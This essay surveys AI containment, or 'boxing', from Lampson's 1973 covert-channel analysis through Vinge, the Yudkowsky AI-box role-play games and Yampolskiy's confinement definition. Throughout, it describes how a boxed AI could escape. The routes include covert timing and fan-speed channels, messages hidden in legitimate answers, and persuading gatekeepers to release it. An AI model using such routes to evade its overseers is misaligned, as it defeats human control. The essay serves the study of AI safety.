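# AI boxing: how containment is defined, which channels it must close, and why persuasion can defeat it

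## Confining a program: the 1973 problem and its three kinds of channel

AI boxing means running a possibly dangerous AI where it can affect the world only through a few paths that people have chosen. In the simplest version, the AI runs on a computer in a locked room with no network connection. A single cable connects the computer to a text terminal outside, where one person types questions and reads the answers. If the room is as well sealed as its builders believe, the AI can affect the outside world only through its text and the person who reads it.

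The box consists of the hardware, the software and the rules people follow around them. A channel is any path by which information or influence passes into or out of the box. The terminal is a legitimate channel because the designers provided it on purpose. The reader is a gatekeeper, a person who talks to the AI or reads its output and can release it or widen its access. An oracle is an AI whose only permitted act is to answer questions. The box is meant to provide containment, which means keeping the AI from exchanging information with the outside world, or acting on it, without permission. "Confinement" is the older word for the same thing, though researchers wrote a definition specific to AI only in the 2010s. Any breach, even a single unauthorised message, counts as an escape, whether or not the AI copies itself out.

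Other terms come from everyday computer security. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. People can still move data across it by copying files to a USB drive and carrying the drive over, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. A sandbox confines a program using software. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a controlled environment that keeps untrusted software away from every system resource except the ones it has authority to use. Social engineering means getting past a security measure by persuading, deceiving or pressuring a person instead of attacking the machine. NIST's *social engineering* entry mostly concerns attempts to obtain passwords and other secrets. A boxed AI would more likely try to get a person to do something, such as widen its connection or carry a file across the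 air gap.

Computer scientists worked out most of the reasoning behind AI boxing in the 1970s, for ordinary programs on shared machines.

### A customer, a service and the service's owner

The founding text, Lampson's three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), is about the time-sharing computers of its day, on which many people ran programs at once while an operating system, the "supervisor", divided the processor, memory and disks among them. One program, the customer, calls another, the service, and gives it data to work on. Somebody else owns the service, and the customer may be unable to look inside it because it may be proprietary. Course notes from UNC give the example of a service that computes a client's taxes, where the client worries that the service will record the figures and sell them.

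Designers in 1973 knew reasonably well how to stop a service from reading data that the customer had not granted it. Lampson's problem concerns the data that the customer must grant because the service needs them to do its job. The service can then harm the customer by doing the work badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, whereas bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer can show when asking for a refund.

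The confinement problem is to constrain the service so that it can transmit nothing to any program except its caller. A glossary hosted by the University of Virginia describes the same aim for a "borrowed program", which may have access to data but must have no way to release them. Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program, including a hostile one, but he did not require every program to keep working under confinement. A misbehaving program might well get stuck during what he already called "an attempt to escape".

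### Seven leaks

Lampson's examples, numbered from zero, range from obvious to hard to notice. A service that has its own memory can store the data and return them when its owner calls it. It can also write them to a permanent file in the owner's directory. If the system forbids that, the service can create a temporary file, as many legitimate programs need to do, and give the owner permission to read it. An owner who checks often enough will be able to read it before it is deleted. The service can also send a message to one of the owner's programs through the system's ordinary facility for communication between programs.

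The next example is the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, and the service can encode the customer's data in it.

Another leak uses file locks. Many systems prevent a program from writing a file while another program has it open for reading. The service can therefore send one bit, a single yes or no, by opening a file or leaving it closed, and it needs no permission to write anything. A program belonging to the service's owner reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files, used the same way, signal when a bit is ready and when it has arrived, so the service can send a stream of any length using only operations the system allows.

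In the last example the service sends information without using anything that looks like a message. It varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the system fetch memory from disk. Those changes slightly slow down or speed up the whole machine, which a program running at the same time can measure. Other users' activity makes the signal noisy, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can still get a message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the system, though the message may travel very slowly. He credited both this example and the file lock to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

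### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted the seven leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places maintained by the supervisor that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. He included the service's own memory, the files, the messages between programs and even the file lock. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load.

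The file lock is a little odd as a storage channel, since locks aren't meant for storing data, and later specialists changed the categories. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that the field came to count storage channels as covert too, alongside "timing channels" like the system load, and to treat the misuse of legitimate channels as a separate subject called information hiding. He adds that nobody could say exactly where storage ended and timing began. Lampson's division is more useful for designing a box, because it sorts channels by what a designer can do about them. A designer can remove a storage channel and lose little, but removing a legitimate channel defeats the program's purpose, and the designer may not know that a covert channel exists.

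### Four rules, and why the simplest one fails

A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information from one call to the next. Lampson thought most systems could enforce this easily. He then stated a rule, *total isolation*, that is enough to confine a memoryless program. It forbids the program from calling any other program.

He then called the rule "quite impractical", and his own examples show why. A "call" here is any transfer of control that the program causes, including requests to the supervisor. The file lock example shows that even innocent-looking requests, such as opening a file to read it, can leak information, so the rule would have to forbid them all. It would also have to forbid the implicit calls a program makes whenever it reads input, needs a page of memory from disk or takes its turn on the processor, because the system load example relies on those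 events. A program that obeyed the rule could therefore hardly run. In lecture slides on the paper (*0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*), Shmatikov makes the general point that a process nobody can observe cannot leak, but that every real process uses a processor, a disk or a network, and others can observe that use.

The second rule, *transitivity*, relaxes the first by letting a confined program call other programs, so long as each is either confined or trusted. To trust a program is to believe that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it. The supervisor cannot itself run under confinement, so the customer has to trust it. A trustworthy supervisor must block every possible leak, so its designers must first list them all. Lampson judged the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but conceded that there was "not likely to be any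 rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He openly based his claim that confinement is possible on the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that his own examples were a complete list.

He thought fairly ordinary techniques would close the storage channels once the designers had found them all. The file lock, for instance, stops working as a signal if the supervisor quietly gives the confined program a copy to read whenever someone else wants to write the original. For the other two classes, legitimate and covert channels, he offered the rule of *masking*, which requires that the caller be able to determine everything the confined program puts into them. The fourth rule, *enforcement*, requires the supervisor to make sure that what the program puts into covert channels matches the caller's specification. If the caller specifies that a job shall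 take ten seconds and read the disk a hundred times, the supervisor makes it look that way from outside by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. An observer sees the same running time and number of reads whatever the data were, and so learns nothing about the data from them.

### The bill

The bill is the only one of the seven leaks that a supervisor cannot simply block, because the owner must receive it. It is also the closest equivalent in the 1973 paper to a boxed AI's terminal.

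The amount of information a bill can carry depends on how many different bills are possible, since an output with *N* distinguishable values carries at most log₂ *N* bits each time. A charge of any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024 can carry up to ten bits, and a choice between two fixed fees can carry one. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". That is small for one bill, but it adds up when a customer is billed repeatedly. At ten bits per bill, 52 bills are enough to carry a 512-bit encryption key.

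Reducing the leak to zero, he wrote, takes "more far-reaching measures", by which he meant masking. The customer, not the service, works out the bill. Industry does this every day with purchase orders, he observed, though he admitted that it looks absurd at first. The vendor publishes its prices, the buyer computes what is due, and the vendor may refuse the order. A trusted intermediary could even do the sum automatically. The service must base any refusal on the price alone, because if it could refuse after reading the data, it could leak one bit by choosing whether to refuse. Information can also leak if the service's owner pays for the computer time the service uses, because the amount of time can encode a message. Making the customer pay for the time closes this channel.

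The scheme works only where somebody other than the service can produce the output. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) considers a case where nobody else can, because the billing routine is buried in a complicated proprietary program that nobody can afford to rewrite. The customer can tell only whether a bill is roughly plausible, and so can no longer guarantee confinement. The customer can only put an upper limit on the damage in bits, which is the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages sent through it.

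Lampson had allowed for such a limit. Enforcing confinement can take substantial resources, and a customer who will accept some leakage can use fewer by bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them. Capacity, or bandwidth, is the amount of information a channel can carry, usually measured in bits per second. Much of the practical work that followed took this approach.

### What it costs to close a covert channel

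In 1975 Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation asked, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, what it would take to implement Lampson's programme in a working system. He thought that a formally stated security policy could close the storage channels by preventing borrowed programs from writing where they should not. He treated covert channels separately and traced them to the perception of time, since the service can make something happen earlier or later and its author can notice when. His remedy was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity, so that other programs' behaviour does not affect it. The difficulty, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, is that users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Removing the clock does not help much either, because a program can estimate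 time by counting the instructions it has executed, as Shmatikov's slides on Lipner point out.

Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook 2007, *Confinement*). According to the Purdue notes, he also thought that closing the covert channel may well be impossible wherever programs share physical resources. His optimism about legitimate channels makes sense for a bill, which has a narrow form and a computable right answer, but it does not obviously extend to free text.

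Even storage channels proved hard to close. A month before Lipner presented his paper, Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, found that one of the two policies Lipner recommended for closing channels opened a new one. Under that policy, any new file takes the secrecy level of the most secret thing its creator has read. If less privileged users can still see that the files exist, a program can send them ten bits by creating between 0 and 1,023 files.

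Many engineers still assumed that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. In a piece on the history site Multicians, T. H. Van Vleck recalls saying so about 1976 to Bob Mullen, a Honeywell colleague who worked with him on Multics, a time-sharing system with strict secrecy levels. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs on a large, normally busy Multics machine at MIT. Text typed into the first came out of the second a few seconds later, at teletype speed, with an occasional X in place of a lost letter. The programs communicated only through the effect of one on how long the other had to wait. Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel. To close the channel created by demand for the processor, the scheduler would have to assign fixed time slots in advance and leave the machine idle when programs didn't use their slots. This is an example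 of Lipner's performance penalty, since people share computers to avoid wasting idle time.

Later figures show that covert channels are common and that tolerating them is risky. Shmatikov's slides cite an analysis of Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, which found 140 variables that programs could both see and alter, 25 of them usable as covert channels. The Orange Book, the US government's criteria for evaluating secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage, since many terminals ran at about that speed. Millen notes that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. One of the simplest defences he has seen is a setting that adds a few milliseconds to every operating system request. A long enough delay can reduce the leak to any desired rate, but it also slows the computer. Even a slow channel can be dangerous,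 since one bit per second is enough to leak a 512-bit key in under nine minutes.

### When the confined program is an intelligent agent

Writers on AI safety adopted Lampson's rules almost unchanged. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), lists masking and enforcement as the minimum requirements for confining an AI. It adds that the AI might still escape through attacks on system resources, which correspond to Lampson's covert channel, or through social engineering, which has no counterpart in his paper.

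An AI box can be less exposed to covert channels than a 1973 time-sharing system. Lipner's pessimism was about shared hardware, and Hook likewise argues in a lecture that the more efficiently a system shares its resources, the greater the risk. An AI running alone on an air-gapped machine has no other users' programs to signal to through the processor or disk. Subtler physical effects remain, but a dedicated computer removes much of what troubled Lampson. The legitimate channel also remains, and in an AI box it can carry much more information than a bill.

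A customer can mask a bill because they can compute it from a price list. Masking doesn't work for an oracle's answers, because a gatekeeper who could determine them in advance would have no reason to ask the questions. Designers can only restrict the form of the answers, as Lampson restricted the form of bills, and accept that some bits will get through.

The harm those bits can do depends on who chooses them. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on leakage used to serve as a rough limit on harm because of an unstated assumption that a program leaking ten bits of a medical record had no reason to leak the worst ten. A strategic agent, one that reasons about what its receiver knows and will do, can use the whole capacity to send the single most damaging fact, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If sender and receiver both see which fact matters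 most, they need no capacity to agree on it, and one bit may be enough. The limit on information still holds, but it supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to send that fact. The last condition is often easy to meet when harm is spread thinly over a long record, and the classical reasoning still applies in those cases. The argument is theoretical and, like Lampson's, assumes a sender inside and an accomplice outside who is waiting for the message.

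A boxed AI may have no outside accomplice, but it could still escape by persuading its operator. Lampson defined confinement as preventing a service from transmitting information to anyone *except the caller*, and none of his rules limits what the service may send to that customer, who already owned the data. The worst the customer could receive was a wrong result, which Lampson expected the customer to notice. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) considers a wider set of recipients, including distant third parties and the researchers themselves, whom an AI might reach through hard-to-control paths. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) says the container must enforce who the AI may communicate with and through what media, and warns that a clever enough system might convince or trick its operator into letting it out. This requires no covert channel, because the AI can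 send its message in plain text over the terminal to the one person permitted to read it, and it escapes if that person acts on the message.

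## Early plans to seal an AI, and the AI-box experiment (1986 to 2002, with later repeats)

Lampson's customer feared that a program would leak data to someone else. In the decades after his paper, people who expected machines more intelligent than humans began to discuss how to box them. An early design for such a container came from nanotechnology and was meant to hold something without intelligence.

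### Drexler's sealed laboratory

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom. An assembler that can copy itself is a replicator, and a badly designed one might escape and multiply like a pest. Engineers would still need a safe place to experiment with them.

Drexler's answer was the sealed assembler lab, a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a home computer. The user steers a simulated arm on the screen, and a real arm inside the device repeats the movements with real molecules. The workspace is no wider than a human hair. Sensors, a tiny demolition charge and a thick shell of diamond composite surround it, and any attempt to get through the layers sets off the charge and destroys the contents. The system would "let out information, but not dangerous replicators or dangerous tools". People could work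 out designs for circuits, materials or medical devices inside the lab, and the public could review their safety before anybody built them outside. To show how strong the walls would be, a later book on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, compares a centimetre of material around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person.

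The design has the main parts of an AI box, but Drexler thought simple replicators would be easy to contain partly because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He called preventing the theft of assemblers "a different and greater problem" because the opponents would be intelligent. He also doubted that any fixed wall could withstand large-scale, organised malice. An AI box has an intelligent opponent inside, so by Drexler's reasoning it would be harder to build than a container for simple replicators.

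To make AI itself trustworthy, Drexler relied more on checks and balances than on containment. He expected builders to give AI systems redundant parts with different designs and to have intelligent machines check one another. He thought speed would help, since a system that thinks a million times faster than people has "more time for second thoughts". He also distinguished "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with human minds, and suggested that an automated engineer might be easier to build than a machine that could pass for a person. He was considering which technology would matter sooner, but the distinction also matters for boxing, because a machine that understood engineering and nothing about people would struggle to persuade anyone to release it. Today's language models learn about both engineering and people from human writing.

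### Vinge's fast prisoner

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge read Drexler as proposing confinement for superhuman AI as well, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. By his account, Drexler held that people could surround such machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge described this as I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" "with a dose of caution". Good had defined that machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and had called it the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

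Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoners, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. A master who takes a minute to type a reply gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare the next message. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought. He called a human-level mind that runs fast "weak superhumanity", and a better kind of mind "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand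 years of doggy living, would arrive at any human insight. His argument against confinement assumes only weak superhumanity, in which the prisoner has far more time to think than its masters but need not be wiser.

The prisoner in Vinge's example escapes through the legitimate channel, because its masters keep it for its advice. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version he published in the *Whole Earth Review*, omits that detail, and the prisoner merely finds "a way to escape".

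Speed helps the prisoner less than one might expect from the numbers, because it multiplies thinking time but the masters still reply at their own pace. If they reply once a minute, a fast prisoner sees sixty replies in an hour, the same number as a slow one, and it can learn how the masters react to a message only by sending it. The masters could also spend months on each piece of advice before acting on it, and Vinge gave no reason why harmful advice would survive the kind of patient inspection Drexler had planned for new inventions. Vinge's argument is strongest for problems where the advice is too complicated for the masters to check, which are also the problems on which they would most want help.

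He also argued against relying on rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. Competition also puts pressure on a physical box, since a developer who widens the channel gets more use out of the machine.

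### Two games in 2002

A reader could accept Vinge's arithmetic and still insist that no message would persuade them to let the AI out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, built a game around that claim. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list message of 6 July, opened with a dialogue that he expected his readers to find familiar.

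One speaker proposes to box a new AI, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" one, which thinks both faster and better than people, would convince the programmers to let it out, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker sees "no chance" of talk alone persuading someone who had decided against it, since it is always possible to say no. The second then offers to play the AI in a private chat channel, with the first as gatekeeper. They will talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper may resolve in advance, as firmly as they like, not to let the AI out. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays $10.

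Yudkowsky had already played the AI twice, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper and $10 at stake in March 2002, and with David McFadzean as gatekeeper and $20 at stake that July. He won both games, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The players had agreed on only two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. On his web page about the experiment, Yudkowsky refuses to say how he won.

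### What each rule tests

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for repeating the experiment. He reports that he had voluntarily followed its restrictions on the AI player in both games. The restrictions on gatekeepers were new, and he wished he had thought of them earlier. Russell and McFadzean had therefore played under fewer restrictions than later gatekeepers.

The central rule is that the gatekeeper must really decide to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. Neither does persuading them to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology device or to grant a restricted internet connection, although a real AI could use either one to escape. The rule therefore excludes the escape Vinge had described, in which the keepers follow helpful advice without realising what it will do. The experiment tests only whether conversation can change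 a person's mind about releasing the AI, and in this respect the AI player has a harder task than a real AI would.

A second rule bars real-world inducements. The AI may promise anything within the fiction, but the person playing it may not offer the gatekeeper real money, arrange for someone else to pay, or make threats outside the game. Otherwise, a release might show only that the gatekeeper preferred a $100 bribe to a $10 reward for refusing. The only real stake is the money the AI player forfeits by losing, which rewards the gatekeeper for refusing.

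Gatekeepers must also talk to the AI for the whole agreed minimum time. Yudkowsky rules out turning away from the terminal and listening to classical music for two hours, because an argument can't be tested on someone who never reads it. For the same reason, the AI cannot lose early. A gatekeeper may not, for example, announce that they will destroy the hardware as soon as the AI asks to be freed. The keepers of a real AI could adopt that policy, so the game omits one of their simplest defences.

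Other rules stop the gatekeeper from stalling. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both players must treat it as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player also decides the result of every test the gatekeeper performs, including an inspection of the AI's source code. The assumption is that an AI this advanced could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. This rule prevents the gatekeeper from winning by inventing a failed test, but it also means the game can't measure how much protection testing would give a real box.

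The gatekeeper may resist logically or illogically, refuse outright, or drop out of character, and has the final word in any dispute about the protocol. The gatekeeper can accept that the AI has cured cancer, admit to having no counterargument, and still refuse to let it out.

A single gatekeeper has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI, and may not consult friends or make the AI address an imaginary committee. Yudkowsky accepts that a badly guarded AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but the dispute was about a person with authority who has firmly decided against release. He suggested variants for other people to try, including a committee that must agree, a gatekeeper who can physically free the AI but has no right to, and a game in which a third-party judge decides whether the AI has won by passing the gatekeeper a Trojan horse. Each would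 resemble a real facility more closely than the original does.

Finally, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky says this rule keeps players from worrying about embarrassing themselves and prevents outsiders from reading a winning argument and concluding that it would never have worked on them. To guard against false reports, he suggests that players publicly announce each game and its stake beforehand and that the loser report the result. A gatekeeper who gave in would post a message saying so, digitally signed if possible.

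### Later games

Yudkowsky played three more games, for a total of five. Justin Corwin ran the largest series, playing the AI in 26 trials. According to the AI Alignment Forum entry, both men won their release on "many - but not all" occasions. Since Yudkowsky won his first two games, he must have lost at least one of the later three. The entry doesn't break down Corwin's results.

The two series also differed in method, so their results can't simply be added together. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him, and they had to listen for at least two hours. Corwin set no time limit and approached his subjects himself. His trials are therefore less open to the objection that only enthusiasts take part, but he could choose whom to approach.

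In 2013, a player called Tuxedage left a fuller record of fewer games. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, the first as gatekeeper against an AI player called Fjoelsvider and the second as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. According to the titles of Tuxedage's other posts, Tuxedage also lost once in January of that year and twice in September, for a total of two wins and three losses.

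Tuxedage's opinions about the odds are hard to reconcile. In the post, Tuxedage calls winning as the AI "ridiculously easy", but also says that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is "a statistical anomaly". In the comments, Tuxedage wrote that very many games had been played but that Yudkowsky and Tuxedage were the only AI players known to have won, and later added a link to one other victory. If Corwin was let out many times, that count is much too low, which suggests that even an experienced player did not have a reliable one.

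When asked later, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought, releasing the AI no longer seemed right. SoundLogic compared the decision to going through a phase that lasted quite a while. Even temporary persuasion can defeat a box, because the gatekeeper only has to open it once.

The original rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or chat with other people during the game. After experience with these rules, Tuxedage banned both. The bans bring the game closer to its purpose, but they also remove two easy ways to resist, so results under the revised rules are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

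Gatekeepers have continued to lose occasionally. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one later loss and summarizes the rules, which still require that any release be voluntary and that the conversation last two full hours.

### How far the results carry

Yudkowsky sometimes calls the game an experiment, but he says its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". The first speaker in his dialogue said there was no chance of giving in, and even an anecdote can refute that claim if it describes a sincere release by someone equally confident.

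Secrecy makes it hard to know whether a release was sincere. One commenter on Tuxedage's post suspected that players hide their transcripts because the winning arguments look weak in retrospect. Another guessed that AI players win by stepping outside the story and using the gatekeeper's real beliefs about the future of AI to pressure them. The protocol forbids real payments and threats but does not clearly forbid this kind of pressure, and a release won that way would be evidence about the game more than about AI boxing. Tuxedage's win is slightly better supported than the others because a third person read the log and confirmed that it followed the rules. At least one log is public, from a game between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

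Supporters of secrecy answer that a published transcript would mislead readers. As another commenter put it, a reader who felt unmoved would have resisted one tactic, but might wrongly conclude that they could resist the tactician. The tactician would have chosen different arguments for a different person. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to check what happened. Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, proposed a compromise: outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public before the game. The game itself would stay private, and everyone could see how firmly the gatekeeper had refused at the start.

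The choice of players raises another doubt. Yudkowsky agreed to play only with people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how it might persuade them. Their confidence makes each of his wins more impressive, but they also came from a small circle of people who already took superintelligence seriously. Critics in Tuxedage's comments argued that members of this circle are unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion, and that most people, including most AI researchers, would just ignore it. SoundLogic volunteered partly out of curiosity about which arguments could work. People with that curiosity may make poor guards, although they are also the kind of people who might want to work with a boxed AI.

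A gatekeeper who gave in lost only $10 or $20 and endangered nobody, whereas a real one might risk a catastrophe. An undated personal page, *AI-Box Experiment*, reports that people later offered Yudkowsky up to $5,000 if he could persuade them, which would weaken the objection about low stakes for any games played on those terms. The fiction also limits what the AI can offer, because its cures and warnings are imaginary, while a real AI could offer a real treatment to a gatekeeper with a sick child. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

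Prison guards rarely let prisoners go, though they spend years among people who badly want to get out and have plenty of time to think about how. By analogy, this seems to favour the gatekeeper, but guards have supports that Yudkowsky's protocol removes by giving one person sole authority. A guard has no right to release anyone, works alongside colleagues, and faces punishment for helping an escape. The guards' record is therefore better evidence about institutions than about individual willpower. It suggests that a box with several gatekeepers, none of whom can release the AI alone, would be safer than the one in the game. It is not evidence of how guards would do against a prisoner much more intelligent than they are.

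One of Tuxedage's commenters replied to that last worry by comparing the AI to an adult trying to persuade a hostile two-year-old to eat vegetables. The adult is far more intelligent but may still fail, because the child pays no attention to the argument. A gatekeeper could resist in the same way only by ignoring the AI, which would defeat the purpose of building an oracle to answer questions.

Defenders of the game usually argue that a human player is a weak stand-in for a superintelligence. The human has a few hours, types at ordinary speed, and can win only if the gatekeeper chooses to release them. If people sometimes succeed under those limits, an AI that understood its gatekeeper much better and had months to work should succeed more often. This inference is reasonable, but the rules also help the AI player. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation, ask a colleague, or have a laboratory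 test a supposed cure and trust the result.

The same defence makes it easy to explain away every loss, since a superintelligence might have won where the human failed. But if every loss were dismissed this way, the results could count for only one side. If a release is evidence that people are easy to persuade, a refusal must be at least some evidence that they are not, though weaker evidence because the persuader was only human.

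None of the series can establish how often gatekeepers release the AI. Even if only one gatekeeper in four were persuadable, two releases in a row, as in Yudkowsky's first two games, would happen on average once in every sixteen pairs of games. The later games add little precision because their rules, stakes and recruitment methods varied, and the larger series lack a full breakdown of outcomes.

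The unknown release rate matters because a real box would have to hold through many conversations. If a gatekeeper has a one in a hundred chance of giving way in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one release over a hundred sessions is about 63 per cent. If the chance per session is one in ten thousand, it is about 1 per cent. The games show that the chance was not zero for a few confident people, but they don't establish whether it is nearer one in a hundred or one in ten thousand for anyone else. To find out, researchers would have to recruit gatekeepers regardless of their views, keep the rules and stakes constant, and publish the refusals as well as the releases.

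## How AI confinement was defined and its channels listed (2010–2017)

The role-play games tested one gatekeeper and one text channel. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter box, a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and called this ideal a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is the runaway process that some people expect once AI systems can design better AI systems.

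Chalmers had presented the idea in a talk the year before. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he compared four ways of creating an AI more intelligent than people and bet on simulated evolution, in which programs compete and reproduce inside a computer. The AI would therefore come into existence in the same virtual world that confined it. Evolution gives designers little control over what the resulting minds want, and minds selected for reproducing themselves have no particular reason to defer to humans, so people would need to inspect them before letting them out.

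The laws of the simulated world would prevent any action inside it from affecting anything outside. Chalmers ruled out "red pills", named after the pill that lets people leave the simulation in *The Matrix*. Researchers would watch how the AI behaved in many environments. If they liked what they saw, they would allow limited communication first, and only later give it a body in the physical world and access to its own code. If they did not, they could leave it in isolation or slow the simulation's clock. Chalmers was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because if its inhabitants were conscious, that would kill them all.

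Chalmers then argued that nobody could achieve the ideal. To learn anything from the simulation, people have to observe it, which lets information leak out and affect them. Because they also control the exit, an AI that knew something about human psychology could behave in ways that made them want to open it, even without talking to them. The designers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in, by refusing to talk to the AI, withholding human writing and removing hints that anyone had designed its world. Some hints would remain, since a world's design reflects its designers. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would, but that the method could give people useful time to observe earlier, weaker systems.

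His claim that a perfect seal is pointless is hard to dispute. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it in terms of secrecy, arguing that completely imprisoning an AI in a virtual world makes all information about the real world classified, so the AI cannot help with any real problem. Some leaks can still be less dangerous than others. For example, an observer who learns only whether a simulated population survived for a thousand generations receives one bit of information.

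His claim that a superintelligence would get out is less certain, because it depends on how much a mind can infer from very little evidence. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes two opposing views. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind would learn much of how the world works from a tiny amount of data. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that gaining knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. If George is right, withholding information could protect people for a long time. The existing theory was not developed enough to settle the question.

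### Yampolskiy's definition

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to make Chalmers's idea precise. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it can exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, only if a confinement authority has authorised the exchange. Under this definition, an AI has escaped if it exchanges information without that authorisation.

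The definition does not specify who the authority is. It could be one researcher, a committee or a written rule, and the choice determines which releases count as escapes. In Yudkowsky's game, the gatekeeper was both able and authorised to release the AI. Read literally, the definition implies that an AI that won the game left with permission and so did not escape. If the facility had required two signatures, a release by the gatekeeper alone would have been unauthorised and therefore an escape. A facility can address this by setting its rules beforehand and not counting anything a person agrees to while talking to the AI as authorisation.

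"Exchange" covers information going in as well as out. Lampson's customer willingly supplied the data and worried only about what came out. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* calls the inward flow "information in-leaking" and warns that knowledge of the outside world could help an AI find and exploit vulnerabilities. For example, a hardware manual that is harmless when given to a tax program could be valuable to an AI running on that hardware.

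In *The AI containment problem*, an essay based on the same work, Yampolskiy gives a processor's cooling fan as an example of a covert channel, because an AI that controlled the fan's speed could use it to send Morse code. He leaves out Lampson's third class, storage, which still matters for AI because files or memory that persist between runs can carry information to a later copy of the same system.

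The definition of confinement restricts even legitimate channels, because permission to use a terminal does not cover everything sent over it. For example, the authority might approve answers to questions about chemistry, and the AI might hide instructions for an outside accomplice in the wording of those answers. The hidden message would be unauthorised even though it was sent over a legitimate terminal.

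By this standard, one unauthorised bit that nobody acts on is an escape, but an authorised answer is not, even if it turns out to be disastrous advice. An engineer can therefore use the definition to judge whether the rules held, but not whether they were good enough to keep people safe.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* later gave a formal definition that separates two ways of leaking. It models the AI as a deterministic Turing machine, an idealised computer in which each step follows from the one before. The machine is contained if neither the way it computes nor any of its outputs encodes or leads to a leak of classified information. The condition on how it computes rules out signals such as a delay that reveals information. This definition is more exact than Yampolskiy's but narrower, because it covers only outward leaks and assumes that somebody has already decided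 what is classified, whereas Yampolskiy's includes an authority that can decide case by case.

Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement of AI was unlikely, and he hoped to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

### A box for running tests

Researchers would want to use that time to test the AI, but a box that satisfies the 2012 definition may not produce test results they can trust. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy therefore wanted a container in which people could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) both safely and reliably, without knowing its motives or abilities in advance. An AGI is an AI comparable to a person at most intellectual tasks.

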